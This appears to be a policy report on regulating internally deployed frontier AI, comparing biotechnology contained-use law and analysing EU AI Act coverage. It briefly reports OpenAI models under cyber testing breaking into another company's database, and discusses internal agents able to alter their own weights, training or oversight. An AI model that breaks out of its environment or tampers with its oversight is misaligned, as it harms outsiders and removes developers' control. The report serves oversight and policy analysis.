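# Regulatory classification of internally deployed frontier AI systems

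## What is internal deployment, and how can a rule classify it?

Internal deployment means making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it, whereas external deployment means making it available to customers, partners or the public. Companies that develop AI usually deploy their newest models internally first. Staff use them to write software, analyse experiments and, increasingly, help build the next model. Some of these models reach customers weeks or months later, and some never do.

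The distinction matters to regulators because many legal duties begin only when a product reaches the market or an outside user. The event or property that makes a duty begin is its trigger. Where release is the trigger, a company can use an extremely capable model internally for months before the duty applies. Biotechnology law draws a similar line, with one set of rules for contained use of modified organisms and another for their deliberate release. This report covers frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. A small group of developers makes them, including OpenAI (the GPT models) and Anthropic (the Claude models).

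### Where internal deployment begins and ends

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". They consider only highly advanced systems with broad capabilities, arguing that small specialised tools seldom pose severe risks inside a company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use almost the same wording but also distinguish internal deployment from development. In their account, a system under development is not yet operational, while an internally deployed system already performs tasks and generates value, though only for its developer.

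The two definitions may classify testing differently. Suppose a model has finished training and forty employees are probing it for dangerous abilities. On Stix and colleagues' wording, internal deployment has begun because the model is available to those employees, and they list experimenting with a system's nascent capabilities among the purposes of internal access. Kwon and Casper's wording is less clear, because a model under test may not be doing any of the company's work. In practice, testing and use overlap. Stix and colleagues suspect that developers find out much of what a system can do by using it themselves, which is known as dogfooding. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the OpenAI models that broke into another company's database in July 2026 were being tested for cyber capabilities at the time, so a rule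 that applied only once a model was in productive use might not have covered them.

The boundary between internal and external deployment is also unclear. Stix and colleagues include contractors, government partners and outside testers among those who may get access before release, but the word "exclusively" in their definition seems to exclude some of them.

Both definitions concern AI systems. An AI system is a model together with the software, tools and interfaces through which it acts, so one model can be part of several systems. If a model answers the public through a chatbot and also runs an agent with access to the developer's servers, releasing the chatbot doesn't make the agent an external deployment.

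### From coding assistant to virtual colleague

Stix and colleagues sort internal uses by how much people delegate to the AI system. At the low end, an employee asks for help with a query or a difficult piece of code. In the middle, a team gives the system part of a project and works from its output. At the high end, the system acts as a virtual worker that makes its own decisions on a whole project, or on so many projects that it replaces entire teams.

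In early 2025 the far end was mostly conjecture, but there are now figures, largely from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a self-reported count of work by coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks over many steps. By mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, total agent running time had been below total human working time. The agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored experiments. High-level planning was a minimal share of their output.

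A later update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, breaks the results down by task. Working alone, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that serves models to users. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, estimated success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. These success rates warrant some caution because, for the September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. Still, agents can sometimes launch a training run, and so commit computing power to a future model, without a person stepping in.

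Anthropic's self-reported numbers support the same conclusion. In June 2026 the company said Claude writes over 80% of its internal code, Transformer reports. Staff with access to its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The productivity figure probably means very little, because it comes from informal polls on the company's chat service, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treated as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) explains that staff had answered with little effort, and that speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same amount.

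METR published its own estimate on 5 November 2026, after about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. This is the closest thing to an outside measurement so far, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic used its right to redact the report to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to avoid giving other developers a road map.

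### How internal versions differ from public ones

The most familiar difference between internal and public versions of a model is what they refuse to do. Before release, developers train a model to turn down harmful requests and add content filters and usage restrictions. They also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research and testing. Stix and colleagues point out that if such a version powers an internal tool, employees may have access to capabilities that the public product blocks. They also expect some pressure to keep internal safeguards weak, because safeguards often reduce performance and a company's reputation depends more on what its customers see. Kwon and Casper add that the company controls the environment and its users are employees rather than anonymous strangers, so it can accept a less restricted model in return for a more useful one.

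Affordances are the tools, permissions and connections that let a system affect the world. A customer's chatbot can't run code on the developer's servers, but an internal research agent might read the company's private code, write to experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Stix and colleagues divide permissions into three types: access to resources such as computing power and information, the ability to write new code, and the ability to execute, for example by merging that code into the company's codebase without human review. They worry most about systems permitted to alter their own or their successors' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), training or oversight mechanisms. They acknowledged that in 2025 there was no public evidence about which affordances internal systems had.

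Employees may also control the system's configuration in ways that customers don't. Outsiders reach a model through a metered and logged interface, but an employee may be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. Stix and colleagues give the example of an employee who instructs a system to always act in that employee's own interest. Internal versions can also change more often. Kwon and Casper argue that without release dates or customers who depend on a stable version, a company can keep fine-tuning a system and connecting it to other systems, so a safety assessment may be out of date within a month.

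Internal use is not necessarily subject to looser controls. On 7 August 2026, after preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI required Astra to run in higher-security research environments. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% over the following week, though increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Internal controls can therefore restrict how a model is used, but in this case the company chose and set them itself.

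### How far ahead internal models run

The setting in which a model runs matters largely because developers don't release every model as soon as it works, and the delay has varied a lot. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023. Stix and colleagues collect other early cases. OpenAI finished Voice Engine in late 2022 and, by their account, made it public in early 2024. Meta used TestGen-LLM, a tool for writing software tests, only on its own platforms. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

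Those examples are old and anecdotal. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 estimated that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average, but individual gaps can be much longer. An OpenAI model that made news for its mathematics in May 2026 was still unreleased in late July, and METR's November report covered three unreleased Anthropic models, the oldest of which had finished training in July. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode on that report (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Rodriguez describes all three as better than any model the public has seen.

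Time is also an imperfect measure of a lead. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, two months now bring about as much progress as four did before October 2025, and a company could keep the same release schedule while the gap in capability widened. Outsiders would have trouble noticing. According to Infobae, Anthropic's published documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, while METR got 1.9 on the company's benchmark index because it included models Anthropic hadn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump.

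### Five things a rule can classify by

A legislature that wants to cover or exempt internal deployment has to choose which facts the classification will depend on. There are at least five candidates.

| Basis | The fact that decides | An example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Where the system runs and who uses it | Duties begin with the first outside user |
| Capability | What the model can do, or a stand-in such as the computation used to train it | Duties begin when tests show skill at cyberattacks |
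| Purpose | What the developer intends the system for | Scientific research is exempt |
| Function | The job the system does in operation | Duties cover any system that helps to train another |
| Company | Who the developer is | Duties cover firms above a set level of research spending |

The following example is hypothetical, but real models have had each of its features. One of the largest AI companies finished training a model in September and has not given any customer access to it. Agents built on a helpful-only version of the model write training code and launch training runs. Early tests suggest that the model finds and exploits software flaws better than anything on sale.

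If a rule classifies AI systems by setting and applies only once a system is released, the developer has no obligations under it before then. A legislature could reverse that result by listing a company's own use as a covered setting.

A rule that classifies by capability covers the model immediately, provided that someone has measured that capability. If the rule uses a computation threshold, the developer's duties might begin even before training ends. If it uses a threshold based on test results, they begin when the developer runs the tests, so a developer that wants to postpone its duties might delay testing.

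The system is harder to classify by purpose. The developer can describe all of this as research, which a broad research exemption would cover but a narrow one might not. Kwon and Casper read the EU AI Act's exemption as covering only systems that exist for the sole purpose of scientific research and development, and this research is meant to lead to a product. The case for exemption would look even weaker once the sales department began using the same system to draft contracts.

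If a rule classifies a system by its function, the result depends on which functions the rule lists. An agent that launches training runs would fall outside a list of sensitive jobs such as screening applicants or granting loans, but would be covered if the list included automated AI research. A system's classification can also change from one week to the next with no change in the model, because staff have given it a new job.

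A rule that applies to the company, as some proposals recommend, covers the model and everything else the developer runs, even a harmless spelling tool. The rule would not cover an identical model run by a firm below the size threshold.

Statutes can combine these bases. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, uses both size and capability when it requires the largest frontier developers to report on the risks of internal use. But setting still has practical appeal because a release is a public event that anyone can date, whereas capability takes expertise to measure and purpose depends partly on what the developer chooses to write down. Legislators who rely on setting are using it as a proxy for how much harm a system could do, which is harder to determine.

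Treating internal use as a stand-in for low risk has some logic. Internal users are few and known to the company, and testing a product in-house before selling it is ordinary prudence. An article in Transformer compares this to a car maker letting its staff drive overpowered trucks around a closed arena, where any wreck stays in the arena. In the same article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, prefers the comparison of a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were never passengers. The arena comparison is better only if harm stays inside the company and having fewer users makes up for weaker safeguards and wider permissions. It also assumes that internal work affects outsiders only through the products a company eventually releases under the ordinary rules. Kwon and Casper dispute that assumption, because the systems a company runs now affect which models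 it will have later, and how soon. Every rule that treats internal use more lightly should therefore be tested on whether "inside the company" is a good proxy for "low risk".

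## How do contained-use rules in biotechnology work?

Biotechnology regulators have long had to decide how far to treat contained use as low risk. The European Community adopted its first directive on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms in 1990. An international treaty and American chemicals law also have contained-use provisions. Containment affects legal duties under all three, but the duties it removes differ.

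### Why a barrier can justify lighter rules

The risk from an organism depends on how much harm it could do (its hazard) and how likely people or the environment are to come into contact with it (exposure). A barrier reduces exposure without changing the hazard. If exposure falls far enough, a regulator can reasonably drop some precautions that would be necessary outdoors.

How much containment an organism needs depends on how much harm it would do if it escaped. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a year's work in an ordinary laboratory carries a 1 in 100 chance of an escape. If the organism would do one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.01 units a year. If it would do 10,000 units, the expected harm is 100 units a year, and the laboratory would have to cut the chance of an escape to one in a million to bring that down to 0.01. A regulator who knows only that an organism is indoors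 therefore knows fairly little about the risk without also knowing what the organism is and how good the barrier is.

The current EU law, *Directive 2009/41/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), follows the same reasoning without multiplying numbers. Users must assess how severe and how likely the possible harm is, then keep exposure as low as is reasonably practicable. The preamble notes that escaped micro-organisms can reproduce and spread across borders. A small leak can therefore lead to a large exposure.

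### The EU directive on contained use

Under the directive, contained use includes modifying micro-organisms and growing, storing, transporting, destroying or otherwise using the modified ones. The work qualifies only if "specific containment measures" limit the organisms' contact with people and the environment and provide a high level of safety for both. Its purpose doesn't matter, so a drug company's commercial production can qualify, as can university research. Disposing of organisms without containment falls outside this directive, and the rules on deliberate release may apply instead.

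The user, meaning whoever is responsible for the work, has to assess its risk. The assessment starts with the harmful properties of the original micro-organism, the inserted genetic material, the vector that carries it in, and the resulting modified organism. Potential harms include disease, harm from the lack of a treatment or vaccine, the organism's spread in the environment, and the transfer of inserted genes to other organisms. Users can draw on existing classifications, such as the four risk groups for natural micro-organisms in an EU directive on workplace safety. Once they have a provisional level of risk, they adjust it for the surroundings and the work itself, including its scale and any unusual operations, such as using equipment likely to produce aerosols.

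Each activity receives a class from 1 to 4. The class formally applies to the activity, so the same organism could fall into different classes in two laboratories, but the organism's hazard largely determines the class. If the right class is in doubt, the user must take the stricter precautions unless the national authority agrees that the evidence justifies less strict ones.

| Class | Risk | Before work begins | Examples of normal laboratory measures |
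|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Notify the first use of the premises; later class 1 work needs no notice | Easily cleaned bench, protective clothing, autoclave (steam steriliser) on site |
| 2 | Low | Notify each use; wait up to 45 days if the premises are new to this class | Restricted access, biohazard sign, treatment of waste to kill the organisms |
| 3 | Moderate | Obtain written consent | Separate laboratory suite, filtered outgoing air, gloves |
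| 4 | High | Obtain written consent | Airlock, shower, filtered air in both directions, complete change of clothing |

The main legal difference is between classes 2 and 3. In premises new to class 2 work, the user may begin 45 days after notifying the authority if it has not objected. In classes 3 and 4, the user can't begin until the authority consents in writing. If the premises already meet the consent requirements for work of the same or a higher class, the authority has 45 days to decide. Otherwise, it has 90 days. Those periods exclude any time spent waiting for further information or consulting the public.

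Higher classes also require more disclosure to the regulator. A class 1 user submits a summary of the risk assessment, while class 3 and 4 users submit the whole assessment and their plans for preventing accidents and for verifying that the containment still works. Users can ask the regulator to keep information confidential, except for the organism's general characteristics, the location, the class, the containment measures and the evaluation of foreseeable harm.

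The EU can exempt types of modified micro-organism from the directive entirely by listing them as safe. Contained work with a listed type needs no assessment or notice, although the list in the 2009 text is blank. To qualify, an organism must be unable to cause disease in healthy people, animals or plants, and must do no environmental harm even after a significant accidental release.

### The contrast with deliberate release

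A separate law, the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), governs deliberate release. According to Ecolex, a database of environmental law, the directive defines this as the intentional introduction of a modified organism into the environment without specific containment measures. The contained-use directive uses nearly the same phrase to define its own scope, so the two laws cover separate parts of the field.

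Biosafety.be's *EU regulatory framework* explains that the release directive requires a case-by-case assessment of environmental risk and sets common objectives for monitoring organisms after their release. The directive has procedures for both research trials and commercial products, so its rules apply even when a scientist plants a modified organism in an open field as an experiment.

A company that moves a modified bacterium from a tank to a field leaves the duties of the contained-use directive and takes on those of the release directive. An assessment made for release can also reduce the duties on indoor use. Once a micro-organism has consent for the market under the release directive, the contained-use directive stops applying to it, provided that the user follows any conditions of the consent.

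The contained-use directive, however, covers only micro-organisms, a category that includes viruses and cultured cells but excludes whole plants and animals. A genetically modified mouse in a cage may therefore fall outside both directives, and whether its owner has containment duties depends largely on national law.

### Two organisms under the EU rules

The following two cases are hypothetical, and the classes are those that the directive's criteria seem to imply.

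A small company modifies a bacterium so that it produces an enzyme for washing powder. The original bacterium is unlikely to cause disease, neither the inserted gene nor the vector makes it harmful, and the modified version is unlikely to damage the environment. It therefore falls into class 1. Before using its laboratory for the first time, the company notifies the national authority of its address, the nature of the work, the class, its supervisors' training and its plans for waste, and attaches a summary of its risk assessment. It can then start work immediately, because the directive sets no waiting period for class 1. Staff wear protective clothing and work at an easily cleaned bench, but the directive doesn't require gloves or restricted access. For its next class 1 project, the company must carry out a new assessment and keep it on file, but it doesn't have to notify the authority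 again.

If the company later inserts a gene for a toxin, it must review the assessment immediately, because the original class may no longer be correct. If the work moves up to class 2, the company must send a new notification, restrict access and treat its waste, even though the laboratory and staff are the same.

The second organism is a virus that spreads through the air, causes severe disease in people and has no vaccine or treatment. A research institute wants to modify it to study how it infects cells. This work would very probably fall into class 4. The institute has never handled such organisms, so it notifies the authority about its premises. It also submits the full assessment and details of the volumes it will grow and its emergency arrangements. It may then have to wait 90 days or longer for consent.

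During that time the authority checks whether the assessment and the class are correct and whether the containment is suitable. It can ask for changes, assign a different class or limit how long the work may last. If a containment failure could seriously endanger people outside, the authority must also ensure that an emergency plan exists before work begins. Bodies that an accident might affect must receive information about the plan without having to ask, and the public must have access to it.

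The institute's laboratory needs an airlock, lower air pressure than its surroundings and filters on incoming and outgoing air, with extra precautions if the virus is small enough to pass through the filters. Staff change all their clothing on entering and leaving. The institute must sterilise waste in an autoclave built into the laboratory and kill any virus in the water from sinks and showers.

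The enzyme company and the institute both intend to keep their organisms in the laboratory, and neither project involves a customer. The directive doesn't base their duties only on setting, so the requirements differ. The company can begin after sending a short notification, but the institute needs a purpose-built facility and written permission.

### The Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is a treaty about moving living modified organisms between countries. Its main control is the advance informed agreement procedure. Before the first shipment, the importing country receives a notification, acknowledges it and decides whether to admit the organism.

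Article 3(b) of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* defines contained use as an operation inside "a facility, installation or other physical structure" where specific measures "effectively limit" the organisms' contact with the external environment and their impact on it. This is narrower than the EU definition in that it requires a physical structure, but it applies to plants and animals as well as micro-organisms.

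Article 6(2) exempts a modified organism from the advance informed agreement procedure if it is destined for contained use and that use follows the importing country's standards. The importing country keeps its right to assess the risks of any modified organism before deciding on its import. The treaty doesn't distinguish between degrees of hazard, so a deadly virus and a harmless bacterium are exempt on the same terms, and any grading by hazard has to come from national law.

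That makes the exemption only as protective as the importing country's standards, which vary widely. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Transit and Contained Use of Living Modified Organisms* (2018) summarises 28 submissions on national practice. Some governments described detailed building requirements and biological containment, such as plants that can't flower or animals that couldn't survive outside. Others were still developing their biosafety rules. One country exempted research from permits, while another required a permit once basic research turned into product development or needed containment above level II.

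The same document reports that the treaty's compliance committee examined 30 import decisions that seven countries had registered as contained use. One country had relabelled ten of them as introductions into the environment before the committee began its discussions, and the committee found that some of the records did concern such introductions. The document doesn't say whether the countries had made mistakes or were trying to avoid the fuller procedure, so it is weak evidence of deliberate evasion, but it does show that governments can disagree about what counts as "contained".

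Field trials were the main difficulty. The committee proposed that every field trial, including a "confined" one, should count as an introduction into the environment. The countries adopted a softer version, recorded by the Convention on Biological Diversity as decision 9/12, which counts a field trial as an introduction only when it doesn't meet the definition of contained use. A developer can therefore still argue that a particular trial was contained, but this is hard for an open field because contained use requires a physical structure.

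### The American exemption for research inside a structure

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates some new micro-organisms under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a law on chemicals. EPA's *Part 725* (2025) applies to commercial work with new micro-organisms that combine genetic material from different genera (groups of related species). Normally a company must notify the agency at least 90 days before making or importing one, and can't start until the agency has reached a decision on the risk.

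Section 725.234 removes this duty for research inside a structure, which the rules define as a building or vessel that encloses the micro-organism and has features designed to keep it in. The exemption has five main conditions:

- The company makes, imports or processes the micro-organism solely for research and development.
- A technically qualified individual, who can understand the risks through education, training or experience, uses the organism or directly supervises its use.
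- Nobody intentionally tests the organism outside a structure.
- The qualified individual selects suitable controls to contain or kill the organism, and a different official of the institution certifies them before the test begins.
- The company warns employees, and anyone to whom it directly supplies the organism for research, of the health risks it has identified.

The controls must account for how well the organism would survive outdoors and how it might get there, whether through air, liquids, waste, insects or cleaning staff. The rules refer to "small quantities" for research but set no maximum volume, because any quantity that meets the conditions counts as small.

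The companion section, eCFR's *§ 725.235 Conditions of exemption for activities conducted inside a structure*, explains how to identify health risks. A company that follows the National Institutes of Health's guidelines on modified DNA can use the procedure in those guidelines. Any other company must review the information it already has, including reports of people reacting badly to the organism, warnings from suppliers and data on health effects. It must then keep records of that review, its controls, its warnings and the names of outside recipients.

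The company does not have to contact the EPA before any step in this process. But the exemption ends when the company uses any amount of the organism for a commercial purpose other than research, and the EPA's definition of commercial manufacture includes manufacture for a company's own use. Suppose the washing-powder company worked in the United States with a bacterium that these rules cover. It could develop the bacterium in its laboratory without notifying the EPA. If it then used the bacterium to produce enzyme in a sealed tank, it would lose the research exemption, even if no live bacterium ever left the building, and would have to notify the agency or qualify for a separate exemption for certain contained activities.

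### An exemption is different from a graded regime

Anyone who cites biotechnology as a precedent for lighter rules on internal AI use needs to specify which rules they mean, because these rules treat containment differently. Article 6(2) of the Cartagena Protocol and section 725.234 remove a duty when work takes place under containment, regardless of the organism's hazard. The EU directive makes containment the condition for entering a separate regime, in which duties increase with the hazard.

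Much laboratory work involves organisms that could do little harm, and requiring advance approval for each experiment would delay research without making anyone much safer. An exemption avoids this delay. The EU directive addresses the same problem by requiring very little of class 1 users, while still requiring consent for the minority of work that is dangerous.

Grading has weaknesses because users classify their own work and have an incentive to choose a low class, and the authority's review is only as good as the information it receives. Grading also requires an accepted ranking of hazards. The EU had a starting point because biologists had already ranked many natural pathogens by the severity of the disease and how easily it spreads. Where the hazard is unknown, the rules require stricter measures instead of treating the work as safe.

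The two approaches partly overlap, since the American exemption requires controls suited to the particular organism, and separate select agent rules cover listed dangerous pathogens and toxins. All of these regimes require measures that restrict the organism, even when there are no outside users. A law that exempted an AI system merely because its developer was the only user would therefore be more permissive than any of them.

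### Who checks the containment, and what follows an escape

Under the EU's contained-use directive, users first assess the risks of their own work. The national authority then reviews notifications and must organise inspections. If new information significantly changes the risk, the authority can require the user to modify, suspend or end the work. Users must review their containment periodically, and the directive's general principles include testing, when necessary, for live organisms outside the primary barrier.

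The American exemption relies more on the institution. One employee selects the controls and another certifies them, so both may work for the company that wants the research to go ahead. The EPA can inspect, demand records and order changes, and a company that disobeys such an order automatically loses the exemption. But because the company doesn't have to announce the work, the agency may not know that it exists. The Cartagena Protocol leaves checking the facility to the importing country.

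The EU directive also covers failures of containment. It defines an accident as a significant and unintended release that could endanger health or the environment, immediately or later. The user must immediately tell the authority what happened, which organisms escaped and in what quantities, what is known about the possible effects, and what measures it has taken. The member state must then ensure that any necessary response takes place, alert any other member states the accident could affect, and report to the European Commission, which keeps a register of accidents and their causes.

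A minor leak of a harmless organism might not meet the contained-use directive's definition of an accident. An accidental escape also does not count as a deliberate release, which has to be intentional. The contained-use directive still governs the accident, so the user's duties continue after the organism leaves the building. The American rules in sections 725.234 and 725.235 contain no equivalent duty to report an escape, although other American laws may require a report.

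## Does the EU AI Act cover models that only their developer uses?

The EU AI Act never mentions internal deployment by name. Its scope depends on terms from EU product law, which mostly concerns goods that one business supplies to another or to consumers, so the terms are an awkward fit for a company's private use of its own model. In the most detailed analysis so far, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) concludes that the Act can be read to cover most internal deployment, though he calls the question open. Pistillo also co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, and Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier version of his argument.

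### AI systems that a company supplies to itself

The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems, so this category includes the frontier models behind chatbots and coding agents. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and to providers that place general-purpose models on the market. The provider can be based anywhere.

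For AI systems, the important phrase is "putting into service", which Article 3(11) defines as supplying a system for first use, either directly to a deployer or "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its staff in Paris access to an internal agent seems to have put that agent into service. Pistillo adds that the definition of an AI system doesn't depend on who provides the input or uses the output, and that Article 2 contains no general exclusion for internal use. The Act doesn't define "supply", but other EU product laws use it to mean making something available, which doesn't require a sale.

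Under Article 2(1), the Act can apply to AI systems in two other ways. Point (b) covers deployers located in the Union. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, so an American developer's Dublin office could qualify even if colleagues in California built the system. Point (c) covers providers and deployers outside the Union if people use the system's output inside it. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign company that runs a research agent abroad and sends the results to its European staff to use.

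A company therefore can't avoid the Act just by keeping its servers outside Europe. It would have a much better argument that the Act doesn't apply if it kept both the system and its output away from its European staff. It is unclear whether selling a product in Europe that an internal system helped build would count as using that system's output there.

Being covered as an AI system may bring few duties. The Act's most demanding rules for systems apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and running an ordinary coding agent probably isn't one. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in July 2026, has also postponed the main high-risk requirements. The duties to assess and reduce the most severe risks apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, identified partly by how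 much computation was used to train them. Whether the Act covers the model inside an internal system therefore matters more than whether it covers the system.

### How Recital 97 connects models to internal systems

Article 2(1)(a) covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. According to the definitions that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, placing a model on the market means making it available on the Union market for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. It isn't clear that a company does this when it keeps a model to itself.

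Recital 97 could bring models that only their developer uses under the Act. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret its articles. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".

The argument applies to a typical internal agent as follows. The company trains a model and combines it with an interface, code repositories and other tools to make an AI system. When employees in the Union start using the system for their work, the company puts it into service for its own use. Under Recital 97, the model then counts as placed on the market, and the duties for models begin to apply.

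Pistillo finds this route the most persuasive because frontier developers rarely get much use from a model without the affordances that a system gives it. On his reading, an internal model that has not been placed on the market falls outside the Act only if nobody has built it into a system that is in service. This group would be small and might include a newly trained model whose weights researchers are still inspecting.

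However, the recital's next sentence limits this rule. Under that sentence, the obligations for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. This exemption would probably cover a model that sorts a company's meeting notes. It wouldn't cover a model that screens job applicants, because screening affects their rights, or one that checks every request to a public chatbot, if the chatbot can't run without those checks.

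According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the recital follows its exception for internal processes with a sentence providing that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", because of their potential for significant negative effects. This order suggests that the exception is meant for less capable models. Without the second sentence, a developer could argue that much of its internal use was exempt. A developer could still argue that no obligation is "relevant" until it places the model on the market, but this isn't very convincing. It would leave the sentence with almost no effect, and the reason given for the sentence applies whoever uses the model. Pistillo mentions the exception only in a footnote.

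Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that a company places a model on the market by using it in its own business. The EU's deforestation law provides some support, because its definition of commercial activity includes use in a trader's own business. But Pistillo accepts that courts may reject this reading because it would leave almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

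His last argument is that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models along with the systems that contain them, it would still apply to internal systems built on narrower models, which are usually less dangerous. That would be an odd result, but the opposing interpretation doesn't require it. One can hold that the Act covers internal systems built on either kind of model, but that the extra duties for general-purpose models don't apply to internal ones.

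### The case against coverage

The best argument against coverage is the wording of the articles. In the consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, Article 1(2) lists rules on placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. For general-purpose models, it lists only rules on placing them on the market. Article 2(1)(a) makes the same distinction, and the definition of putting into service in Article 3(11) refers only to AI systems. The drafters are unlikely to have made this distinction in all three provisions by accident.

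Another difficulty is that Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from its definition of a general-purpose model. An unreleased model that helps researchers with their experiments seems to fit this description.

Pistillo would answer that the exclusion ended when the company built the model into an internal system and staff started using it. The exclusion covers a model only before it is placed on the market, and on this reading Recital 97 treats such internal use as placing it on the market. A developer could object that the recital's rule applies only to general-purpose AI models, and that under Article 3(63) its research model isn't one. The outcome depends on which provision is applied first, and the Act doesn't specify the order.

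Pistillo cites judgments of the EU's Court of Justice for the principle that a recital can clarify a rule but can't override it. He uses this limit against Recital 109, which seems to exempt anyone who merely uses a model for scientific research from the duties for models, and so goes further than the Act's own research exemption. A developer could likewise argue that Recital 97 can't bring unreleased models under the Act if the articles leave them out.

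The rule in Recital 97 is easier to defend than the one in Recital 109, because the articles don't settle what counts as making a model available on the market. A court could read Recital 97 as filling in that detail without contradicting the articles. Still, coverage of internal models depends heavily on a sentence outside the operative text, and a developer facing a large fine would have good reason to challenge it.

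The Commission's position favours coverage. It released guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025 (Arnold & Porter, *Generally Speaking*, 2025). Pistillo quotes one of their examples of placing a model on the market, which is a model "used for internal processes". If the example follows Recital 97, it presumably means only processes that are essential to a product or affect people's rights. Even then, it is hard to reconcile with the view that placing a model on the market requires an outside customer. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission enforces these rules, so they indicate which companies it might pursue.

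The EU could have settled the question when it amended the Act in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, describes its changes as targeted amendments to address implementation problems. A marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows that Article 2(1)(a) still names general-purpose models only when providers place them on the market.

### The two research provisions

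If the Act covers internal deployment in general, a developer may still rely on one of two research provisions. They are easy to confuse because both use the phrase "put into service".

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on an AI model or system until the developer places the result on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo suggests that the exempt work could include planning a model, training it on large quantities of data and refining its behaviour afterwards, although the Act doesn't specify which of these steps count. If "putting into service" includes own use, the exemption ends when the company's employees begin using the system, even if no customer ever does.

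Article 2(6) exempts an AI system or model if its developer built it specifically for scientific research and development and put it into service for that "sole purpose". The exemption continues after deployment, but only if the developer built the system for that purpose and uses it for nothing else.

Recital 25 supports a narrow interpretation of both research exemptions. An AI system used in research remains subject to the Act unless it was specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company that buys an ordinary AI system for its laboratory therefore doesn't get an exemption. Product-oriented research and testing is exempt only until the developer puts the resulting system into service or places it on the market.

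It may be hard to tell when testing ends, because testing and internal use overlap. An engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug in the company's software may be evaluating the model, but the company also keeps the repaired code. The exercise would count as testing under Article 2(8), but it might also count as first use under Article 3(11). Usually, only the developer will have records of when testing became use.

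Neither of the AI Act's research provisions requires containment, unlike the American exemption for research on micro-organisms. As worded, Article 2(6) could exempt a research model with unrestricted internet access.

### What the chemicals regulation adds

The Act doesn't define scientific research or product-oriented research. Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's main regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction and exempts scientific research from some of its duties.

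Under REACH, scientific research and development means experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. According to guidance from the European Chemicals Agency, conditions are controlled if measures are in place to minimise or control the exposure of people and the environment, for instance by giving only qualified people access to the substance and collecting the waste. Product and process orientated research means scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance. The guidance's example is scaling up a production process in a pilot plant or in full-scale production.

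Pistillo takes two tests from this, scale and purpose. Scientific AI research would take place at laboratory scale under controlled conditions and wouldn't aim to improve AI capabilities, products or model training. His main examples are model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. OpenAI, for instance, has trained models similar to the outdated GPT-2 with most of their weights forced to zero, which makes their internal workings easier to separate. Product-oriented research would include finding ways to use computer chips more efficiently in training, or developing new training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems.

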